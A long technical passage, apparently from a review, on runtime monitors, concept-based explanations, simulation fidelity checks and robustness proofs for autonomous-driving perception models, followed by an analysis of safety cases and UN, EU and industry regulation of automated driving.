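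The reverse rule, "a person should have a body part", is used to find person boxes that contain no person. It separated wrong boxes from right ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.93 for Mask R-CNN, but the best F1 score was only about 0.25 because such errors are rare. They made up 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's person boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's. At EfficientDet's rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of the good boxes would produce about 100 false alarms per 10,000 boxes and at most three correct ones.

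Both rules depend on the probes. For EfficientDet, the overlap between the probes' masks and the true masks ranged from 0.14 for ankles to 0.34 for eyes. Masks that spill over the edge of a person can cause false alarms, and a pedestrian with only the torso visible may not trigger an alarm, because "torso" isn't on the list. Schwalbe and colleagues later found that probes also do worse against some backgrounds, so the rules' error rates may differ between streets.

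### Later monitors with readable rules

Later work kept human-readable rules but often changed their inputs. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (2023) describes FuzzOD, a monitor that uses fuzzy logic to compare a detector's output with depth and motion estimates from a separate network. In tests of a self-parking car, the detector usually failed to recognize an animal in the car's path because its training data contained no such objects. FuzzOD needs only evidence that something is there, not a concept of "animal", so it still raised the risk level, which triggered a stop.

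*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead learns fuzzy rules about the conditions under which a perception component becomes untrustworthy. Such a rule can warn that detections are generally unreliable in the current conditions, but it doesn't indicate that the component missed a particular person.

Rules can also cover events over time. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) gives a robotics example in which a gripper holding an object must not drop it before reaching the deposit box. The paper defines terms such as "holding" through embeddings, so engineers don't have to train a new detector for each one. A similar rule for driving might require the perception system to keep a pedestrian on its object list for a few seconds after they walk behind a van.

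### Why a monitor can fail together with the model

The body-part rule works only if the detector's activations represent the leg. Suppose the leg is so dark that the early layers discard it. The activations $a$ are then the same as for an empty pavement, and any monitor $g$ that reads only these activations must give the same result for both scenes:

$$a(x_{\text{leg}}) = a(x_{\text{empty}}) \;\Rightarrow\; g(a(x_{\text{leg}})) = g(a(x_{\text{empty}}))$$

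In practice the activations would be similar rather than identical. If the leg probe outputs 0.1 and the person score is 0.05, the Łukasiewicz alarm is 0.05, so the monitor gives no warning when one is needed. The rule can catch an error only if the information is still present at the probe's layer and is lost in later layers.

Monitors that use activations without concepts have the same limit. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) uses a lidar detector's activations to predict whether the detector has missed a road user in the area ahead of the car. The monitor computes five statistics for each channel, such as the mean and the maximum, and tracks them over four frames. It achieved an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single frame. Early and middle layers gave the best signal, which is consistent with later layers having lost some of the evidence.

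The monitor is far from usable as a warning because it raises too many false alarms. To catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also had to flag 75.9% of the frames without one. In a test set of 918 faulty frames and 5,101 sound ones, that means about 872 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. The activations may still contain a better signal, since statistics over the whole scene could easily miss one small pedestrian. The detector's own confidence was worse than chance as a warning, with an AUROC of 0.436, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and so more confident detections.

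The same problem arises when a driving model's written reasoning serves as the rule. *Drive the Thoughts* checks whether the trajectory matches the action stated in the text. The best monitor reached an F1 score of 0.82, but only on cases where people had already judged the reasoning reliable. In that group, seven of nine unsafe trajectories contradicted the text, as did 10 of 15 in a separate set of hazardous scenes. The other seven unsafe trajectories across the two sets agreed with the text, so a consistency check could not expose them. If a model fails to detect a pedestrian, it may well output "the road is clear" and drive on, and the check would find no contradiction.

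### A second opinion from a concept bottleneck

One way to reduce shared failures is to use a separate network. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, built a small concept bottleneck that checks each detection without access to the detector's activations:

1. Cut the detected box out of the camera image.
2. Convert it into a single-channel image of edges, using a filter designed to ignore colour and lighting.
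3. Run a concept bottleneck on the result. It scores ten parts (head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people; wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars) and derives the class from these scores.
4. Raise an alarm if this class differs from the detector's.

When an alarm goes off, an engineer can look at the part scores and easily see why a "person" with no head, arm or leg is suspicious.

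The edge filter made the bottleneck far more robust. It slightly lowered the accuracy for people on clean images, from 89.3% to 87.4%, but raised it from 34.6% to 84.7% with artificial fog and from 35.3% to 65.4% with snow.

The researchers used the bottleneck as a monitor to look for hallucinated objects, meaning boxes that overlap no labelled object of their class, in the output of the detector YOLOv5 on MS COCO. It flagged only 4% of the hallucinated people and 12% of the hallucinated cars. But when the researchers examined more than 50 of the cases it had not flagged, most involved missing or inaccurate labels. The true share of hallucinations it flags is therefore unknown, and the check may be just as useful for finding labelling errors.

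Further training on examples of a particular detector's mistakes changed the results greatly. The table shows how well the monitor found false positives of another detector, SqueezeDet, on KITTI. False positives here are boxes that overlap the true one too little, so they include badly placed boxes as well as hallucinations.

| Class | Errors found, before | Errors found, after | Correct alarms, before | Correct alarms, after |
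|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1% | 95% | 83% | 72% |
| Car | 7% | 56% | 96% | 81% |

This improvement makes the monitor depend on one detector's typical mistakes, so an update to that detector may require new training. It is also less clear that the alarm is still based on the named parts. Keser and colleagues trained the concepts and the class jointly, and *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that joint training can lead to concept leakage. Keser and colleagues report concept accuracies that are all above 90%, but these come from the original dataset, not the retrained monitor. Measuring the retrained monitor's concept accuracies on KITTI would show whether concepts such as "leg" still correspond to the body parts they name.

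After an alarm, checking the detection with another sensor would be safer than deleting the box. At 72% precision, 28 of 100 pedestrian alarms concern correct boxes, so deleting every flagged box would remove these real pedestrians from the planner's list. Half-hidden people are especially at risk, because a crop that mostly shows a van contains few body parts, and the researchers note that their method can't distinguish well between a badly placed box and a partly covered object.

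The check also needs a box to start from, so it can't help when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) addresses missed objects, but its monitor goes back to reading the detector's own activations, without named concepts. When tested with Faster R-CNN on KITTI, the monitor failed to flag about 20% of the frames with a missed object, and its F1 score of 0.70 implies that nearly four in ten alarms were false. The monitor does show which layers contributed most to the prediction, but an engineer can learn little from that about what the detector missed.

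### How independent the second opinion is

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) combines both approaches. Its monitor compares the activations of the detector YOLOv8 with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and rejects an image when the two are inconsistent. Without the monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. In the images the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 found 84.5%, at a setting meant to reject no more than 5% of the safe images. Three monitors that used only YOLOv8's activations raised the figure only slightly, to between 65.1% and 65.5%.

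Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, which weakens this evidence for a second network. Their monitor learned from labelled successes and failures, while the three others saw only successes. A classifier that used DINO alone and had the same labels reached 69.1%, so the combination clearly matters, but there was no test of a monitor with the same labels and only YOLOv8's activations. The gain was also much smaller in images with rain, snow or fog, from 66.1% to 71.4%. A car can't skip a difficult image the way a test can, so it has to slow down or use another source of information.

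A check that uses a different sensor is more independent than one that only uses a different network. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) calculates what the radar should measure if a vehicle's predicted position, size and heading are right, and compares this with the actual radar points. Unlike a bottleneck that uses the same camera image, this check can still work if the sun blinds the camera.

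It would be a mistake, though, to multiply the error rates of the model and the monitor as if they were independent. Suppose each fails on 1% of pedestrians. If the failures are independent, both fail for 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If they have a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, the rate is

$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p) = 0.0001 + 0.3 \times 0.0099 \approx 0.0031$$

or about 1 in 330, which is 30 times as often. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, found such correlations between networks trained for the same task. Using data from different simulated sensors reduced the correlations but didn't remove them. Their experiments used handwritten digits, so the exact values don't carry over to traffic, but the causes probably do. Two networks may both have seen too few people in dark clothes, and a van hides a pedestrian from the camera and the lidar alike.

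Monitors that look for unusual inputs don't solve this problem either. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses general-purpose vision networks, independently of the detector, to find images that differ from the training data. But a pedestrian behind a parked van is an ordinary street scene, so there may be nothing unusual to find. The most useful measures of any monitor are how often it raises an alarm on frames where the model has missed someone and how often it raises a false alarm on all other frames.

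### Does the model use the same evidence in simulation?

Engineers test perception models extensively in simulation before release because dangerous situations are rare on real roads. They often check a simulator by comparing the model's outputs on a real scene and a simulated copy of it. But the model can produce the same output for different reasons. It might find the edge of the road from the kerb in the real image and from an unnaturally clean strip of grass in the simulated one. Its success in simulation would then be weak evidence that it can find the edge of a real road without grass.

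Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, combine a counterfactual search with named classes to look for such differences. Their method, "concept-decisive feature fidelity", first searches for a changed image $x'$ that moves the model's output towards a target:

$$\big(s(x') - s_{\text{target}}\big)^2 + w \cdot \operatorname{mean}|x' - x| + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(x')$$

Here $s$ summarizes the output in one number, such as the steering angle or the average probability of "drivable road" over the image. In addition to the usual penalty on the size of the change, a total variation term penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. Averaging the size of the change at each pixel over the three colours gives a map $M$ of the evidence that supposedly mattered.

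A separate network then assigns each pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, building or person. The method shrinks the map and the labels to a grid of 16 × 16 cells and computes the average of $M$ over the cells of each class $k$:

$$c_k = \frac{\text{sum of } M \text{ over the cells of class } k}{\text{number of cells of class } k}$$

Finally, it compares the real image with the simulated one:

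$$\text{C-DFF} = \frac{1}{19}\sum_{k=1}^{19}\big(c_k^{\text{real}} - c_k^{\text{sim}}\big)^2$$

Suppose buildings fill 50 cells in both images, and the map values in these cells add up to 1.0 in the real image and 0.5 in the simulated one. The averages are 0.02 and 0.01, so the shift for buildings is −0.01, which means they matter less in simulation. If nothing else differs, C-DFF is $0.01^2/19$, or about 0.000005. The individual shifts are more useful than this total because an engineer can use them to decide which part of the simulator to examine.

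### Results for 2,126 pairs of scenes

The team paired 2,126 images from five KITTI drives with their copies in Virtual KITTI 2. They tested two outputs of a network called YOLOP, one for drivable road and one for lane lines, and a small network that predicts the steering angle. They used three of the drives to set thresholds and the other two for testing. The table lists the largest average shifts, and how far the search typically ended from its target in a check of 50 simulated images per model.

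| Model | Matters more in simulation | Matters less in simulation | Median distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | terrain (+0.0097), wall (+0.0094), sky (+0.0076) | traffic sign (−0.0090), truck (−0.0062), building (−0.0048) | 0.404 |
| Drivable road | car (+0.0030), pole (+0.0030), wall (+0.0025) | building, fence, truck | 0.0015 |
| Lane lines | wall (+0.0020), sky (+0.0018), pole (+0.0007) | terrain, fence, traffic sign | 0.0088 |

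The steering model has by far the largest shifts, but its results are the least trustworthy. The paper's threshold for a search coming close enough to its target is 0.08, and the median for steering is five times that, so in at least half of the cases checked, the changed image did not produce the intended output. The paper counts all 50 searches as "valid", but this only means that they finished without a numerical error. A map from a failed search shows where the optimizer altered pixels while searching for a change in steering. Those alterations were not sufficient, so the map isn't a counterfactual explanation. The claim that the steering model relies more on terrain and sky in simulation is best treated as a guess until someone repeats the search with more steps or a weaker penalty and keeps only the cases that reach the target.

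The search reached its targets for the two YOLOP outputs. But it changes pixels directly, without a generator, and such searches tend to find adversarial patterns. A high value for "wall" may mean that the model uses walls to find the road, or that faint noise in wall regions is especially effective at changing the output. An engineer could test this by giving the simulated walls a more realistic texture and checking whether the output changes.

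The sizes of the shifts aren't comparable across models either, because the method doesn't rescale the values. If one model needs changes twice as large everywhere, its C-DFF is four times as high even if the relative importance of the classes is the same. This could explain some of the difference between steering and lane lines, where the 90th percentiles across test pairs differ by a factor of almost ten.

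*Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version of the method, which compared the maps directly, without classes, and averaged several searches per image. The team used the same 2,126 pairs but held out 425 for testing. On those 425, the rank correlations between output agreement and map agreement were weak (−0.21 for steering, −0.09 for drivable road and 0.13 for lane lines), and only the one for steering was clearly different from zero. The researchers conclude that the maps show differences that can't be seen in the outputs. However, noisy maps would also produce weak correlations. Running the search twice on the same image, or on two nearly identical real frames, would show how much of the difference is noise.

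Such real pairs would also give a better threshold. *C-DFF* sets its limits so that 90% or 95% of the real-simulated pairs in the first three drives pass, so a simulator that was equally wrong everywhere would pass most of the time. The 2025 paper mentions setting limits from matched real images instead. Safaei and colleagues describe their thresholds as summaries for one benchmark, not safety guarantees.

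None of the three models detects pedestrians, and the coarse grid would cause problems for a model that did. Each cell covers about 78 × 24 pixels of the original image, and the method keeps only one label per cell. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide would appear in the grid only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the class "person" would get a value of zero in both images, which counts as perfect agreement.

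## What explanations can and cannot certify about a driving system

Manufacturers seeking approval for a driverless vehicle increasingly have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Concept-based and counterfactual explanations can supply some of this evidence, but they contribute least to showing that the vehicle is safe enough overall, which is the claim that matters most to an authority.

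### The parts of a safety case

According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a safety case under the United Nations' new rules consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence, which the responsible authority reviews. For pedestrians who step out from behind a parked van, the parts might look like this:

- The claim is that the vehicle hits such pedestrians no more often than a competent and careful human driver would.
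- The operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which the claim holds, is one city's streets by day, without snow, at up to 50 km/h.
- The evidence comes from simulation, a test track and public roads.
- The argument gives reasons why these results support the claim, for example that the tested streets resemble the rest of the city and that the vehicle runs the software version that the engineers tested.

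Explanations are mainly relevant to the argument in a safety case. If most of the evidence comes from simulation, the argument has to assume that the perception model relies on similar features in simulated and real scenes. C-DFF addresses that assumption, although its thresholds are not safety guarantees. An explanation that doesn't support any step of the argument adds nothing to the safety case. For example, if an explanation shows that a detector represents legs, someone still has to show that this makes the detector miss fewer people.

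### Refuting a claim and proving one

Take the claim that a model ignores cars on the left. Let $x^-$ be a scene without such a car, $x^+$ the same scene with one, and $f$ the model's output. The claim is then

$$f(x^+) = f(x^-) \quad \text{for every scene } x \text{ in the operational design domain}$$

A single pair of images can refute the claim that a car has no effect on a model's output, if the model gives the two images different outputs. The classifier in OCTET's user study had a planted bias that made its output depend on a car, so one good counterfactual would have been enough to refute the claim. But the two images must differ only in the car, and both must belong to the domain the claim covers. If the edited car floats above the ground, the pair refutes only a claim that covers floating cars.

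No number of pairs with equal outputs proves the claim, because the next scene may be different. A search that finds nothing is still some evidence, and one can estimate how much. Suppose cars on the left affect the output in 1% of scenes, and the search finds the effect in 80% of the scenes where it exists. The probability that a search over 150 independent images finds nothing is

$$(1 - 0.01 \times 0.8)^{150} \approx 0.30$$

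Lowering this to 5% would take about 370 images. The 80% is an assumption, which engineers can check by planting known flaws in copies of the model and counting how often the search finds them.

The simplest way to guarantee that a model doesn't use an input is to withhold it. Motzkus and Bernhard's test suggests that one driving model doesn't use its rear camera, but unplugging the camera would guarantee it. A concept bottleneck offers a weaker guarantee. It should keep information that isn't on its list of concepts from reaching the decision, but some can leak through.

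Most claims in a safety case concern frequency. A detector will certainly miss some half-hidden pedestrians, and an authority needs to know how often. A collection of counterfactuals doesn't show how often this happens, because the search that produces them deliberately looks for images that change the output.

### What failure-free tests establish

Statistical testing does address frequency. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the probability of seeing no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which this probability is 5%:

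$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.1% after 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in those trials raises the bound to about 0.16%.

The trials have to be independent. If 3,000 video frames show only ten pedestrians, and the detector tends to either find or miss each person in every frame where that person appears, the engineer has closer to ten trials, and the bound is about 26%.

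The bound on the detector's miss rate holds only for the mix of conditions that the engineers sampled. If 1% of the 3,000 trials involve a half-hidden pedestrian, the bound for these pedestrians is based on only 30 trials and is about 9.5%. A detector that misses one in fifty of them would still have a 55% chance of detecting all 30. Explanations can identify conditions that deserve their own sample. If counterfactuals suggest that the detector struggles with dark coats, the engineers can collect several thousand encounters with half-hidden people in dark coats and calculate a separate bound.

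Fatal accidents are far too rare for this approach to work before release. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the EU, suggests an indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving 16 hours a day would need about five years. Waymo's 200 million autonomous miles amount to 10 million hours at an average of 20 miles per hour, which would not be enough even if no one had died. Even a system with half the permitted death rate would usually fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death.

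An alternative to counting crashes is to count more frequent events that tend to precede them. In October 2026, the European Commission presented results on such indicators to a UN working group. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation, the data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time to collision with 0.832. Near-crashes give narrower statistical bounds because there are more of them, but using them as evidence of safety requires showing that a system with few near-crashes also has few crashes. That relationship could differ between human and automated drivers.

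### What a robustness proof covers

Formal verification can prove a claim about infinitely many inputs at once. The earlier toy model outputs "stop" if $2a + b - 4$ is positive, and it gives the scene $(3, 1)$ a score of 3. If each input changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the score falls by at most $3\varepsilon$. The output therefore remains "stop" for every change with $\varepsilon < 1$, so no counterfactual exists in that region.

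Real networks are harder because each layer applies a nonlinear function. Consider a small network that computes

$$\max(0, a) - \max(0, a - 1)$$

For $a$ between 1 and 3, the result is always 1. A simple verifier that tracks the range of each term separately gets 1 to 3 for the first and 0 to 2 for the second, so it can show only that the difference is between −1 and 3, not that it is positive. An exact verifier checks each combination of zero and positive units. With 30 undecided units, there are up to $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion. Newer tools avoid most of this work by combining good bounds with a limited number of splits.

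In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of networks with ReLU units is NP-complete, and verified properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each of those networks had 300 ReLU units and only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. An engineer can use these inputs to write a meaningful requirement, such as what the network must output when the other aircraft is far away. The inputs to a camera-based perception network are pixels, and nobody has a formula for the set of all images that show a half-hidden pedestrian.

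Proofs for image models therefore usually cover all small changes to one particular image. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, works for large networks because it treats them as black boxes. It adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and takes the most common output. If that output occurs with probability at least $p > 0.5$, no change with a straight-line length below

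$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and all of 1,000 noisy copies give "stop". By the rule of three, $p$ is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, so $R$ is about 1.37. (The guarantee is thus partly statistical.) In the earlier example of an image with 100,000 pixels, the invisible adversarial change had a length of 0.95, so the guarantee rules it out. Blacking out the 300 pixels of a brake light had a length of 17.3, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

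On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct outputs for 49% of test images against changes of length 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reached 71% by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 pixel image with three colours, alters each value by about a third of one brightness step. Newer methods may certify more images or larger changes, but a guarantee against every change as large as a brake light switching on would be undesirable, because the output should change when the light comes on.

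One can also verify a model against a transformation with few parameters, such as brightening the whole image by up to 10%. Such a proof covers a change that people recognize, provided someone can write it as a formula. Replacing the formula with a generator from a counterfactual method would allow richer changes, but the proof would hold only for scenes the generator can produce.

None of these proofs shows that the output is correct. A detector that never reports a pedestrian is perfectly robust.

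### When the vehicle succeeds and a component fails

All three kinds of evidence can concern a component or the whole vehicle, and results for one don't carry over to the other. In the CW-Net cyclist test described earlier, a backup braking system, not the planner, stopped the robotaxi every time. A test of the vehicle would have recorded successes, even though an explanation faithful to the planner would have led someone to expect a collision.

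Safety cases often rely on redundancy. Suppose engineers assume that the planner fails to respond to 1% of cyclists and that the backup fails independently for 0.1%. Both would then fail for 1 cyclist in 100,000. If the planner actually ignores every cyclist, both fail for 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times more often. Vehicle tests may not reveal the difference, because even at the higher rate, 1,000 test encounters with cyclists would include no failures 37% of the time.

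Ordinary records could have exposed the planner's failure. The EU regulation requires a vehicle to log the start of each emergency operation, which would probably include braking by a backup system. An engineer who saw such an entry for every cyclist would know something was wrong, even without an explanation of the planner's network. An explanation would then help the engineer find the cause.

The gap also exists for perception models. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may do no harm if the tracking software retains the person's detection from the previous frame. A perfect detector doesn't help if the planner never receives its output. A safety case has to identify which component handles each hazard and include tests of that component with the others switched off where possible.

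### What the United Nations rules require

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicle types. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement whose members include the United States. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the framework was expected to take effect in about a month. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of a United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July. Members of the other agreement are expected to begin incorporating the global rules into national law, but they can decline if they give the reason in writing, according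 to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

Manufacturers have to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets them choose how to determine this and does not presume that any one approach is better. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the global rules set no single performance threshold. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative said the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests.

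Testing still matters a great deal. The regulatory paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* require manufacturers to explain how they select scenarios, which metrics and targets they use for coverage of the operational design domain, and why the combined results from simulation, track and road are sufficient. Miles driven count as evidence only to the extent that they cover relevant situations. Foretellix, which sells software for this kind of testing, goes too far in concluding that they are not evidence, since the quoted text includes road testing among its three sources.

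The paragraphs that Foretellix quotes require manufacturers to explain their choice of tests, but none requires an explanation of why a network produced a particular output. Concept-based explanations could help manufacturers choose those tests, for example by showing that shadows should have their own scenarios.

The authorities also still have work to do on the rules. In October 2026, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and the UN has set up a workshop on putting the rules into practice. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance that may cover safety cases.

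### Explanation, records and performance in EU law

The EU regulation of 2022 contains several provisions that resemble a demand for explainable AI but mostly ask for something else.

| Requirement | Type of demand | Role for explanations of the network |
|---|---|---|
| List all inputs, with "a description of how each variable affects the ADS behaviour" | explanation of the system | direct, if the variables are meaningful to people |
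| Show how the developers determined that the software implements the intended logic | evidence about development | possible supporting evidence |
| Present an argument for the safety concept that is "understandable and logical" | explanation of the safety argument | indirect |
| Log collisions, emergency operations and failures with time, position and software version | records | none |
| Slow down by at least 20 km/h before hitting an obstructed pedestrian | performance | finding out why a test failed |

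The provision on inputs comes closest to requiring an explanation, and it fits a modular system well. A manufacturer can describe how the distance to a pedestrian affects braking. The provision's meaning is much less clear for an end-to-end network whose inputs are millions of pixel values. An authority might accept a description of what each camera contributes, or it might expect something closer to a list of concepts.

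The logging requirement includes the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate", but a simple code such as "obstacle detected" would probably be enough of an explanation. The code would help investigators reconstruct the sequence of events, but it wouldn't show which features of the image led to the detection.

The regulation sets a performance requirement that covers our pedestrian behind the van. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h or less must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something obstructs the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The authority can test this on a track without knowing anything about the model's activations. The manufacturer must also show that risk doesn't increase overall or in any safety-relevant scenario compared with manual driving, so a good average can't make up for poor results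 with partly hidden pedestrians.

The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The amendment adds rules for automated valet parking and removes the limit on how many such vehicles can be approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. However, it leaves vehicles to the type-approval rules, and the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new ones.

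### Three technical standards

Industry standards add some detail, though they bind a manufacturer only if a law or contract refers to them. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when no part has broken, such as a missed pedestrian. Kuznietsov and colleagues report that the standard requires quantitative acceptance criteria or validation targets for each hazard, but doesn't specify them for AI-based functions or give guidance on designing such functions.

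ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including training and test data, validation and the assurance argument. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and revised in 2022 and 2023, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address and leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer. Neither document requires concept vectors or counterfactuals. Developers can use them as supporting evidence, for instance to show that they checked whether the model relies on backgrounds in the training data.

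### Does safety assurance need interpretability?

Kuznietsov and colleagues call explainable AI essential for safe and trustworthy driving, because developers need it to find faults and regulators need it to audit systems. They write that safety-relevant systems can't rely entirely on black boxes, which were "not currently certifiable for safety" in 2024, but they don't claim that explanations are sufficient. Lack of interpretability is one of four safety problems with machine learning in cars listed by Salay and colleagues, whose analysis Atakishiyev and colleagues cite. The others are that training can give different results on the same data, that training data may omit critical situations, and that measured error rates may be unreliable.

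These last two problems are the best reason to want explanations. If the training and test data omit the same situations, a low error rate does not measure how the detector performs in them. An engineer who discovers that the detector relies on zebra crossings can predict trouble on roads without them before anyone tests it there.

In October 2026, Japan raised concerns at the UN about end-to-end driving systems, including limited insight into their decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty in finding the root cause of an accident. It proposed discussing whether such systems need their own requirements. End-to-end systems are on the agenda for the UN working group's meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

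The opposing view is that tested performance is what counts. Authorities license human drivers without examining their brains, and approve medicines based on trials even if nobody fully understands how they work. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods can't reliably justify individual decisions by medical AI, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. The comparison with human drivers is weaker than it looks, though, because examiners can assume that a person who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a grey coat, but they can't assume this of a neural network.

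Explanations can also create false confidence, and an assessor who finds one convincing might ask for fewer tests. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overwhelmed them. This was a different task with a much simpler model, but studies of vision models have found similar problems. Over a third of the participants who saw OCTET's counterfactuals missed the planted flaw, and people shown Kim and colleagues' saliency maps did little better than chance at identifying what the network relied on.

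The Netherlands has proposed a different approach, in which authorities would check how a manufacturer manages data, training, validation and changes, without setting technical requirements for the AI itself. One stated advantage is that updated models wouldn't need a new approval. This is hard to reconcile with the UN's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), which requires renewed certification when a software update significantly modifies certified functions. Retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere, so old test results and explanations don't automatically apply to the new version.

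On balance, approval should depend primarily on performance, because the central claim is about how often the vehicle causes harm, and only testing and monitoring can measure that. Requiring a good explanation for approval would also be premature, because the results of explanation methods depend heavily on example images and settings that the manufacturer chooses. But testing can't cover everything, and its results need interpretation. Authorities could reasonably require manufacturers to investigate the cause of serious failures and test the suspected cause on new scenes. Explanation methods would often be the quickest way to find a possible cause to test.

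### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | What an explanation can contribute | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores cars on the left | one sound counterfactual refutes it, but no number of them proves it | a design that withholds this information, or a proof over a defined set of inputs |
| The detector missed this pedestrian because of the van's position | strong support, if moving only the van restores the detection | the same change in a simulator or a staged scene, with an edit that leaves the van in place as a control |
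| The detector's activations register a visible leg | strong support from a probe that works on new streets | tests at different distances and against different backgrounds |
| The detector uses the leg to detect the person | good support from steering or ablation | controls with random directions, and real images of partly hidden people |
| No invisible change to this image alters the output | an adversarial example refutes it | a robustness proof for changes of a stated size |
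| The detector misses fewer than 0.1% of half-hidden pedestrians | no direct support, but ideas about which conditions to sample | about 3,000 independent encounters of this kind without a miss |
| Success in simulation carries over to the road | signs that the model relies on different features in simulation | matched tests in simulation and on real roads |
| The planner stops the vehicle for cyclists | a warning if the planner doesn't represent the cyclist | tests of the planner with the backup disabled, and logs of emergency braking |
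| The vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | little direct support, but help in finding and repairing faults | a complete safety case, with tests across the operational design domain and monitoring after release |
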